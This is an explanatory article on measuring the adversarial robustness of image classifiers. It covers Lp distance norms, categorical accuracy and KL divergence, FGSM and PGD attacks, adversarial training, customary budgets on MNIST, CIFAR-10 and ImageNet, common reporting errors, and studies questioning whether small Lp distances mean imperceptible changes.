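# Measuring adversarial robustness with Lp distance, categorical accuracy and KL divergence

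## What does an adversarial robustness test measure?

An adversarial robustness test measures how much a machine-learning model's output worsens when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. The tester takes a set of inputs with known correct answers, runs an algorithm that searches for small, damaging changes to each one, and records the model's output on the changed inputs. Researchers developed most of the methods on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list.

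Three measures describe the outcome. Lp distance measures how much the input changed. Categorical accuracy is the share of pictures whose top-scoring class is still correct, and Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities moved. Each applies at a different point in the classifier's computation from pixel values to a label.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a digital image as a list of numbers. A colour image h pixels high and w pixels wide has 3 × h × w of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports its results with these values scaled to run from 0 to 1, as does much of the literature.

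Robustness tests often use two sets of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values, and fall into ten classes such as cat, dog and frog. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes. Classifiers commonly take them at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. Older experiments often use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 grey values each.

The classifier, usually a neural network, turns this list into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, written $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for K classes. A function called softmax then converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

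$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. For example, if a classifier with three classes (cat, dog, frog) assigns logits of 4, 2 and 0 to a photograph of a cat, softmax gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the label is "cat". Reducing the probabilities to a label discards much of the information, since a cat probability of 0.51 would have produced the same label.

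### Adversarial examples

By 2004 spammers were getting past simple filters by adding innocent words to their messages. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that deep neural networks could be fooled in a similar way. They coined the term "adversarial example" for an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes the network err. For each image, they searched for the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that would make the network give a chosen wrong label. They altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled every one an ostrich. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, and the altered pictures looked the same as the originals.

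Random noise lowers accuracy much less than tailored distortions do. In the same work, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable to people, yet about half of them still received the correct label. Tailored distortions of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect of small adversarial changes to the large number of input values. Consider a model that computes a score by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the products. An attacker who may change every value by at most ε does the most damage by changing each one by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n input values and weights of average magnitude m, these changes add up to a shift of ε × m × n in the score. At ε = 8/255, a common setting, the shift is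 about 96 times the average weight magnitude for a CIFAR-10 image and about 4,700 times for an ImageNet one. Random changes mostly cancel out, which would explain why noise is a weak attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common deep networks behave enough like a weighted sum for the same trick to work. In their best-known demonstration, they changed a photograph of a panda by ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image file, and GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon. On CIFAR-10, they raised one network's error rate to 87.15%, with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong labels. They used ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixel values in that test, so this ε is not directly comparable to one on the 0-to-1 scale. Researchers are still studying the problem. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from essentially the same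 definition and credits the 2013 paper with the first observation.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write x for the original image, y for its correct label, f for the classifier and δ for the perturbation, the difference between the attacked input and the original. The tester sets a budget ε, the largest Lp distance that the attacker may use. As Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, set it out, the attacker then tries to solve

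$$\max_{\delta} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

where d is the number of input values. The first condition keeps the change small, and the second keeps the result a valid image. L is a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse.

The tester cares about wrong labels, but the attack maximises a loss because the loss changes smoothly, or nearly so, as the pixels change, and an attacker can follow its slope. The label stays the same and then flips all at once, so an attacker can't use it to work out which direction to try.

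The usual choice is cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. It is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

For the invented cat photograph, it is −log 0.867, or 0.14. It approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches one, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

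Margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced for attacks, ignores the probabilities and compares two logits:

$$\mathrm{margin} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$$

For the cat it is 2 − 4 = −2. A positive value means that some wrong class scores higher than the correct one.

The two losses can give quite different test results. Suppose someone multiplies all the model's logits by ten, so that the cat's become 40, 20 and 0. Every image keeps its label, but the cat probability is now within about two billionths of 1, and the slope of the cross-entropy is almost zero. Computer arithmetic may round the slope to exactly zero, and then an attacker who follows it makes no progress. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model. Nearly all the entries in its gradient were zero, and the model looked more robust than it was because an attack on cross-entropy had little effect until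 they divided the logits by a constant.

Two attacks dominate the literature, and both use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The gradient gives, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and how steeply. For a limit on the largest change to any single value (the L∞ measure), one formula covers both:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

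The attacker moves every value by a step α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then brings any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the 0-to-1 range back within those limits. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step with α = ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which increases the loss despite its name, takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient at each, often starting from a random point within ε of the original.

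Neither method is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart but had very similar loss values. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Croce and Hein later traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy problem just described, so the conjecture does not justify trusting a single run with default settings.

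### What the attacker knows and wants

A budget is one part of a threat model, which states which changes the attacker may make, how large they may be and what the attacker knows. (Croce and Hein use "threat model" more narrowly, for the set of allowed inputs.) *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, the type of system, and the stage of its life cycle at which the attack takes place. Robustness tests of this kind concern attacks that alter only the input to a trained model. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) calls these evasion attacks, to separate them from poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data.

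In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs, but can still train a substitute model, attack that, and use the resulting images against the target. Szegedy and colleagues observed such transfer on MNIST. Digits they altered to fool one network caused a 20.3% error rate in a smaller network they trained separately, while somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors.

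The result also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, say "ostrich". The formulas differ only slightly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both versions of FGSM. The untargeted attacker adds a step that raises the loss for the correct label, and the targeted attacker subtracts one, which lowers the loss for the target label. The two goals can differ greatly in difficulty, and some wrong labels are much easier to reach than others. Carlini and Wagner therefore reported their targeted attacks for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest.

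### One image through the test

Suppose a white-box, untargeted attacker runs PGD on the cat photograph with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The classifier and the figures below are invented, but the arithmetic is correct.

| Stage | Original image | Attacked image | Measurement at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | x | x + δ | Lp distance: 8/255, or about 0.031, under L∞ |
| Logits (cat, dog, frog) | 4.0, 2.0, 0.0 | 2.5, 3.0, 0.5 | Margin loss: from −2.0 to 0.5 |
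| Probabilities | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.359, 0.592, 0.049 | KL divergence: 0.56 nats |
| Label | cat | dog | Accuracy: from correct to wrong |

Lp distance compares two images, so it does not depend on the classifier. KL divergence compares the classifier's probabilities for the two images, and the tester can compute it without knowing the correct label. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. To compute accuracy, the tester uses the correct labels to mark each prediction as right or wrong, then averages the results over the whole set.

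A weaker attack on the same photograph might change the logits to 3.0, 2.9 and 0.5. The cat probability would fall from 0.867 to 0.503, and the KL divergence would be 0.30 nats. But the predicted label would still be "cat", so accuracy would not change.

### Adversarial training

The most common defence feeds the attack back into the training. In adversarial training, the developer generates attacked versions of the training images, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model on them, with new attacks as the model changes. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with two layers:

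$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights and S is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximisation is the attack described earlier. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images.

Goodfellow and colleagues made the idea practical with FGSM, which was fast enough to run throughout training. On MNIST, the error rate of one type of network on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But a network can learn to classify the narrow set of images that a one-step attack produces and remain vulnerable to others. Mądry and colleagues found that, for large perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM images had no resistance to PGD, so they trained against PGD instead.

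Their CIFAR-10 results, with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, also illustrate how much one model's score depends on the test. The adversarially trained network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. White-box attacks lowered its accuracy to 56.1% with FGSM, 50.0% with 7-step PGD and 45.8% with 20-step PGD. When the 7-step attack was computed on a separately trained copy of the network, accuracy was 64.2%, and when that copy had received only ordinary training, it was 86.0%. Only the lowest of these figures comes close to describing the network's robustness, so an accuracy under attack is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and the attacker's access. RobustBench, a public leaderboard and code library, fixes these conditions. Its CIFAR-10 example uses an L∞ budget of 8/255 and AutoAttack, a combination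 of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled. A model from 2019 scores 59.53% on this test.

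## How do Lp norms measure the size of a perturbation?

A perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, one for each value that the attacker could change. An Lp norm reduces them to a single number. If δ has entries $\delta_1$ to $\delta_d$, the general formula is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The exponent p controls how much a few large changes count compared with many small ones. Robustness tests use four versions:

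$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0 \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|$$

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

L0 is the number of values that changed, and L1 is the total amount of change. L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images when each is treated as a point in d-dimensional space. L∞ is the largest change to any single value. It is the limit of the general formula as p grows, because the largest change then outweighs the others.

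L0 is not strictly a norm. A true norm doubles when every entry of the vector doubles, but L0 counts the changed values, and that count stays the same when each change is twice as large. *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020) describes L0 as "not a real norm in the mathematical sense" but, like most of the literature, still lists it with the others as a distance measure.

L0 also has two conventions for colour images. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs. They saw no sense in letting an attacker change a pixel's red value but not its green one. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) instead perturbs each colour value separately. An L0 budget of 20 therefore allows up to 60 changed colour values when pixels are counted, and up to 20 when colour values are counted.

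### The shape of the allowed set

Given a norm and a budget ε, the allowed images are those within distance ε of the original. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes this set as a ball centred on the original image with radius ε, though it only looks like a ball under L2.

The shapes are easiest to picture for an image with just three values. Under L∞ the allowed set is a cube with sides of length 2ε, since each value can move independently by up to ε in either direction. A perturbation at a corner of the cube changes every value by the maximum. Under L1 the allowed set is an octahedron whose six corners lie on the axes, so a perturbation at a corner changes only one value, by the full ε.

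For an image with three values, the L0 set with a budget of one consists of three lines through the original image, one along each axis. With a budget of two, it consists of three planes. These lines and planes end only where a value reaches 0 or 1, because the budget limits how many values change but not how far each one moves. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) therefore also limits the change in each pixel according to how much the colours vary among its neighbours. An attacker can then change only a few pixels, and each only moderately.

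L1 and L2 both let an attacker make many small changes instead of one large one, but L2 allows more of them. Changing 100 values by 0.01 each gives an L2 distance of 0.1, the same as changing one value by 0.1. The L1 distance of those 100 changes is 1, the same as changing one value from black to white.

### Four measurements of the same change

The table gives all four distances for some simple perturbations, with pixel values on the 0-to-1 scale and L0 counted in values.

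| Perturbation | L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: every value changes by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-10: every value changes by 2.3/255 | 0.009 | 0.50 | 27.7 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-10: one value changes by half its range | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: 20 pixels turn from black to white | 1.00 | 7.75 | 60 | 60 |
| ImageNet: every value changes by 4/255 | 0.016 | 6.09 | 2,361 | 150,528 |

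An L2 budget of 0.5 allows both the second and the third perturbation, which have little else in common. Which change is larger also depends on the norm. Changing every value by 8/255 is more than three times as large as changing one value by half its range under L2, but one sixteenth as large under L∞. The ImageNet perturbation changes each value by half as much as the first CIFAR-10 perturbation, yet its L2 distance is 3.5 times as large because the norm sums over 49 times as many entries.

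### Inequalities between the norms

Any perturbation satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2 \le d\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The first chain becomes an equality when only one value changes, and the second when all values change by the same amount. The L2 distance can therefore be anything from one to √d times the L∞ distance. Since √d is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet, you can't infer much about one distance from the other. If an attacker changes only k values, k replaces d in the second chain, which narrows the range.

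Digital images add a lower limit. In a file with b bits per value, two different values differ by at least $1/(2^b-1)$, or 1/255 for the usual 8 bits. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) uses this to derive

$$\|\delta\|_p \ge \frac{\|\delta\|_0^{1/p}}{2^b - 1}$$

Altering all 3,072 values of an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image produces an L2 distance of at least 0.22 and an L1 distance of at least 12.05. However, most attacks compute with continuous values and can make smaller changes until the result is saved as an ordinary image file.

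The first chain also implies that, at the same ε, the L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball, which lies inside the L∞ cube. The same budget can therefore be a much harder test under one norm than under another. An L2 budget of 0.5 is a standard setting on CIFAR-10. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, because no value is more than 0.5 from the middle of its range. No classifier could then do better than guessing.

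Researchers therefore use a separate budget for each norm. RobustBench set 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, used 12 for L1. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of attacks that change only a few pixels, let the attacker change 20 pixels on robust CIFAR-10 models and 20, 50 or 100 on ImageNet. For L∞, a common budget on ImageNet is 4/255, and Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 on MNIST.

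| Images | Norm | Customary budget | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.3 | Move every value by 30% of its range |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 8/255 | Move every value by 3.1% of its range |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | Move every value by 2.3/255, or one value by half its range |
| CIFAR-10 | L1 | 12 | Move every value by just under 1/255, or 12 values by their full range |
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 20 pixels | Recolour 2% of the pixels freely |
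| ImageNet | L∞ | 4/255 | Move every value by 1.6% of its range |
| ImageNet | L0 | 20, 50 or 100 pixels | Recolour 0.04% to 0.2% of the pixels freely |

These budgets are conventions, and the norm inequalities show that robustness within one guarantees little robustness within another. A classifier that withstands every perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image with an L2 distance up to 0.5 also withstands every L∞ perturbation up to 2.3/255, but not necessarily up to 8/255. If it withstands every L∞ perturbation up to 8/255, it is guaranteed to withstand L2 perturbations only up to a distance of 0.031.

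Models that are robust under L∞ or L2 can still have little resistance to attacks that change only a few pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested its new attack on nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, five of them robust under L∞ and four under L2. When the attack could recolour 20 pixels, it lowered the accuracy of the L∞ models to between 3.1% and 8.5%, and that of the L2 models to between 6.4% and 11.8%. Two models trained on few-pixel attacks kept 34.8% and 58.0%. The L∞ and L2 models did have some protection, since an ordinary network fell to 0.1% with only ten pixels changed.

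### The most damaging perturbation of a linear score

The norm also determines what the best attack looks like. The simplest case is a score that is a weighted sum of the input values, with weights $w_1$ to $w_d$. A perturbation δ changes this score by

$$w \cdot \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i$$

and the attacker wants to make the sum as large as possible within the budget.

Under an L∞ limit of ε, each term is at most $\varepsilon |w_i|$, and the sign-based attack of Goodfellow and colleagues reaches this maximum for every term. The total change is then $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which is ε times the L1 norm of the weights.

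Under L2, the attacker chooses the direction of a step of fixed length ε. The sum $w \cdot \delta$ equals $\|w\|_2 \, \|\delta\|_2$ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is largest when δ points along w. Its value is then ε times the L2 norm of the weights.

An L1 limit of ε caps the total change across all input values. In a linear model, changing one value by one unit shifts the output by the size of that value's weight, so the attacker's best strategy is to put the whole change on the value with the largest absolute weight. This shifts the output by ε times the L∞ norm of the weights.

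All three results fit one rule:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \, \|w\|_q \qquad \text{where} \quad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. L1 and L∞ are dual to each other, and L2 is its own dual. With invented weights of 4, −1 and 8, the rule gives these results.

| Norm of the budget | Best perturbation | Change in the score |
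|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (ε, −ε, ε) | 13ε |
| L2 | (0.44ε, −0.11ε, 0.89ε) | 9ε |
| L1 | (0, 0, ε) | 8ε |

Over a short enough distance, a neural network's loss behaves like a weighted sum of the changes to its input, with the gradient as the weights. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) used this in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* to show that a small attack of size ε under one norm raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the gradient. They then trained many small networks on CIFAR-10, using several defence methods at different strengths, and attacked them with PGD. The average size of a network's gradient predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever defence method was used.

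Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' results also suggested that protection under one norm carries over to others. The L1 and L2 norms of the gradient were almost exactly proportional across the networks, so training that reduced one also reduced the other. This is consistent with the few-pixel results because the perturbations differ in size. They used an L∞ budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, and the gradient hardly changes over so short a distance. Turning a black pixel white is a much larger change, so the gradient at the original image is a poor predictor of its effect.

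### How the norm shapes each attack

The fast gradient sign method takes the best L∞ perturbation from the table above and replaces the weights with the gradient. This is why it and PGD under L∞ both use only the sign of each gradient entry.

For an L2 budget, PGD divides the gradient by its own length:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha \, \frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2}$$

Each step then has length α, however steep the loss is, and changes each value in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that value. If the resulting perturbation lies outside the ball, the attacker multiplies the whole perturbation by $\varepsilon / \|\delta\|_2$ to bring it back. Under L∞, the projection limits each entry separately to between −ε and ε.

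An attacker who follows the L1 rule literally takes a bad step, because changing one value at a time takes far too long. The rule also ignores the limits of the pixel range. A single value can move by at most 1, and usually less, so a budget of 12 must be spread over many values. Croce and Hein worked out the best L1 step within these limits. The attacker pushes the value with the largest gradient entry all the way to 0 or 1, then the next largest, until the budget runs out. For an image with random pixel values, this typically changes more than 2ε values, or over 24 at ε = 12. Their attack starts by changing more values than this, a fifth of the total in each step, and changes fewer as it proceeds.

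L0 attacks need a different method because the allowed set is not convex (a straight line between two allowed images can pass through images that are not allowed) and each changed pixel can change by a large amount. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured how well the gradient predicts the effect of recolouring one more pixel. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was only 0.10 to 0.28 on the nine RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet models.

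The paper's attack therefore uses the gradient only to propose changes. It starts from k random pixels and at each step swaps some of them for others, favouring pixels where the gradient predicts a gain. It sets each new pixel's colour values to 0 or 1 according to the gradient's signs, and keeps the swap only if it moves the classifier closer to an error. A version that kept every swap left 9 to 29 percentage points more images correctly classified. In 17 of 18 main comparisons, the full version was stronger than the standard combination of three attacks or within one percentage point of it, with less than half the maximum computation.

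Robust accuracy thus depends even more on the choice of attack under L0 or L1 than under L∞. Croce and Hein found that earlier work had overestimated robustness under L1 because it used weak attacks.

### Do larger images make attacks easier?

The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues implies that vulnerability rises in proportion to the number of input values, d. The same L∞ budget would then shift a model's score 49 times as far on an ImageNet image as on a CIFAR-10 image.

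Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this estimate. Developers usually start training with smaller random weights in layers that have more inputs, so that the signals in the network keep a steady size. The typical weight shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The sum of d such weights grows only like √d, which makes the factor between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet 7 instead of 49. They proved the square-root law for a broad class of networks at the start of training, and found that it holds for every Lp norm with p of at least 1, provided that the budget allows the same change per value:

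$$\varepsilon_p = \varepsilon_\infty \, d^{1/p}$$

To test whether the law still holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels. The L1 norm of the gradient still grew like √d, and vulnerability rose with it, while clean accuracy did not change with size. Copied pixels add no information, so the extra vulnerability had to come from the networks. Adversarial training weakened the effect, and at high strength it removed the effect but lowered clean accuracy somewhat.

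In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images from three datasets to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so that each size showed the same content. The first dataset has 15 kinds of vegetable seed, the second has 30 kinds of food, and the third has images from ten AI generators, which the classifier must match to their generators. They trained 192 networks in all, covering four types of network for each dataset and size, with each of four treatments: ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, and removal of noise from the input.

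They attacked each network with an L2 version of PGD that had practically no limit on perturbation size, stopped at the first wrong label, and recorded how far each image had moved. They measured this distance as the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes, which equals $\|\delta\|_2^2 / d$. For each network they reported the MSE within which the attack succeeded on 90% of the images that the network had originally classified correctly. From 64 to 400 pixels, the threshold for the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20.

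In these results, larger images look more vulnerable in some units but not in others. The table converts the thresholds for the most robust networks into two more units, the root-mean-square change per value (the square root of the MSE) and the ordinary L2 distance.

| Dataset (64 → 400 pixels per side) | MSE | Root-mean-square change, in 255ths | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.000667 → 0.000043 | 6.59 → 1.68 | 2.9 → 4.6 |
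| Food | 0.000316 → 0.000057 | 4.53 → 1.92 | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| AI-generated images | 0.000071 → 0.000003 | 2.15 → 0.45 | 0.9 → 1.2 |

The change per value fell by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8, but the L2 distance rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, so the larger images were harder to attack by that measure. Under the square-root law, the change per value would fall 6.25-fold and the L2 distance would stay the same. The measured effect is weaker, perhaps because most of the networks compared had been adversarially trained. An L2 budget chosen for small images is a weaker test on large ones because it allows a smaller change per value.

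One of the four network types resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it, so the main network always receives the same number of values. Its MSE threshold still fell tenfold with ordinary training on the vegetable seeds, which complicates any explanation based on the size of the network's input.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested a popular theoretical explanation for adversarial examples. Several proofs show that such examples are unavoidable in high dimensions if the images of each class are spread widely enough through the space of possible images. The classes in these datasets were too concentrated for the proofs to guarantee adversarial examples at the measured distances. The share of the space they occupied shrank at least exponentially as the number of dimensions grew. The paper does not establish whether the trend comes from geometry, the data or the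 design of the networks.

### Units and reporting errors

A distance is comparable with another only if both use the same unit, and papers differ on several points.

The most common difference is the pixel scale. A budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale is the same as 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0-to-1 scale. Converting from the 0-to-1 scale to the 0-to-255 scale multiplies L1, L2 and L∞ distances by 255, so an L2 budget of 0.5 becomes 127.5. It multiplies the MSE by 255 squared, or 65,025, and leaves L0 unchanged. *Foolbox* (2017), a software library for robustness tests, avoids the problem by dividing all values by the allowed range before computing a distance.

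Normalisation causes errors that are harder to notice. Many classifiers subtract the average pixel value of the training set from their input and divide by the standard deviation. A tester who measures distance after this step gets a larger number for the same change. In the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the standard deviation was about 0.2, so readers have to multiply the reported training strengths by 0.2 to compare them with 0-to-1 pixel values. With that standard deviation, a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, becomes 0.157 after normalisation. A tester who applies 0.031 to the normalised values instead allows a change of only 1.6/255, which makes the model seem far more robust than it is.

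Averages are easy to confuse with norms. *Foolbox* offers the mean squared and the mean absolute difference, which, unlike norms, divide by the number of values. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8/255, the L2 distance is 1.74, the root-mean-square distance is 0.031 and the mean squared distance is 0.00098. Carlini and Wagner describe L2 in passing as "root-mean-square" distance, although their formula contains no mean.

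A relative distance divides the size of the perturbation by the size of the image, usually $\|\delta\|_2 / \|x\|_2$, so it depends on the image's brightness. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a relative distance of 6% for a uniform grey image with values of 0.5, and 31% for a dark one with values of 0.1.

Clipping to the valid range can make the actual distance smaller than the budget, because a value already at zero cannot be lowered. If an attack tries to lower a quarter of the values in a CIFAR-10 image and all of them are already at zero, an intended L2 distance of 1.74 shrinks to 1.51. Testers should therefore measure the distance on the final image. Under L1, clipping can also weaken the attack. Croce and Hein found that two earlier versions of PGD projected the perturbation onto the L1 ball and then clipped the image, which undid part of the change and kept the attack from reaching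 some images within the budget. Projecting exactly onto the set of images that satisfy both limits takes about as long to compute, and it lowered the measured robust accuracy in almost all of their comparisons.

Rounding the budget is a smaller error. An old snapshot of the RobustBench leaderboard, with entries up to November 2020, marks six CIFAR-10 models as using an L∞ budget of 0.031 instead of 8/255. The rounded budget is about 7.9/255, a difference of just over 1%, but neighbouring entries in that part of the ranking were often less than 0.1 percentage points apart. The difference is also larger if the attacked images must be valid 8-bit files, because values can then change only in whole steps of 1/255, and a budget of 7.9 steps allows only seven.

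## Does a small Lp distance mean a harmless change?

A robustness test counts a failure whenever the model mislabels an image within the allowed Lp distance of the original. This is fair only if the correct label hasn't changed, so testers assume that it hasn't, and often also that a person would see no difference between the images. An Lp norm guarantees neither, because it combines pixel differences without regard to what the image shows.

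*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) shows that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. It isn't necessary because some similar images are far apart, so tests that limit Lp distance miss attacks that people would hardly notice. It isn't sufficient because some images that are close together show different things, so the tests can penalise a model for correctly changing its output when the content of the picture changes.

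### Similar images with a large Lp distance

Slightly rotating or shifting a photograph hardly changes how it looks, but it changes the value of almost every pixel. Where dark pixels border bright ones, a pixel's value can change by nearly the full range.

Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 examples from earlier work, in which a small rotation and shift led a network to label a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. In both, at least 3,010 of the image's 3,072 values had changed. The L2 distance was at least 15.83, about 32 times the usual budget of 0.5, and the L∞ distance was at least 0.87, about 28 times the usual budget of 8/255. Raising the budget to include such changes would not help, because an L∞ budget of 0.5 already lets an attacker turn every image solid grey.

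### Close images that people label differently

To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States for three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L∞. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. One group saw original images, another saw ordinary adversarial images, and a third saw images altered to mislead people as well as the network. The researchers reasoned that if separate groups disagree about what two images show, the images must look different. They did not ask how similar two images looked, because people can judge similarity in many ways.

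For the L0 study, a member of the team edited handwritten digits in a photo editor, trying to change as few pixels as possible. The edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, or about 35 per digit, slightly fewer than the ordinary attack did. For L2 and L∞, an algorithm produced both groups of attacked images at the same distance from the originals, increasing a measure of visual similarity for one group and decreasing it for the other.

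| Study | Distance from the original | Accuracy on originals | On ordinary attacks | On attacks meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

So at the same distance, people may recognize one image almost as well as the original and misread another most of the time. But the CIFAR-10 distances are large by current standards. An L2 distance of 6 is 12 times the usual limit, and an L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that it might be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds.

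### When the model should have changed its answer

An invariance-based adversarial example changes the correct label but not the model's label, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) showed that such examples exist within the usual Lp budgets, and that training against ordinary attacks can make models more vulnerable to them.

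A classifier that labels every image "cat" is an extreme example. No perturbation can turn its correct answers into wrong ones, but it also does not respond to changes that matter. A less extreme classifier might first turn each pixel of a handwritten digit pure black or pure white, depending on whether its value is below or above 0.5. This removes most small perturbations and makes the classifier very robust under L∞. But an attacker can draw a 4 over a 1 in greys that keep every pixel on its original side of 0.5, and the resulting black-and-white image will be the same.

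Jacobsen and colleagues built an attack that works without using any model. To alter an image of an 8, for example, it slightly rotates, shifts and rescales training images of other digits and picks the result closest to the original, which might be a 3. It then changes the 8 towards the 3 within the allowed Lp distance. Under L0, it groups the pixels that differ into clusters and copies only some of the clusters, to keep the number of changed pixels low.

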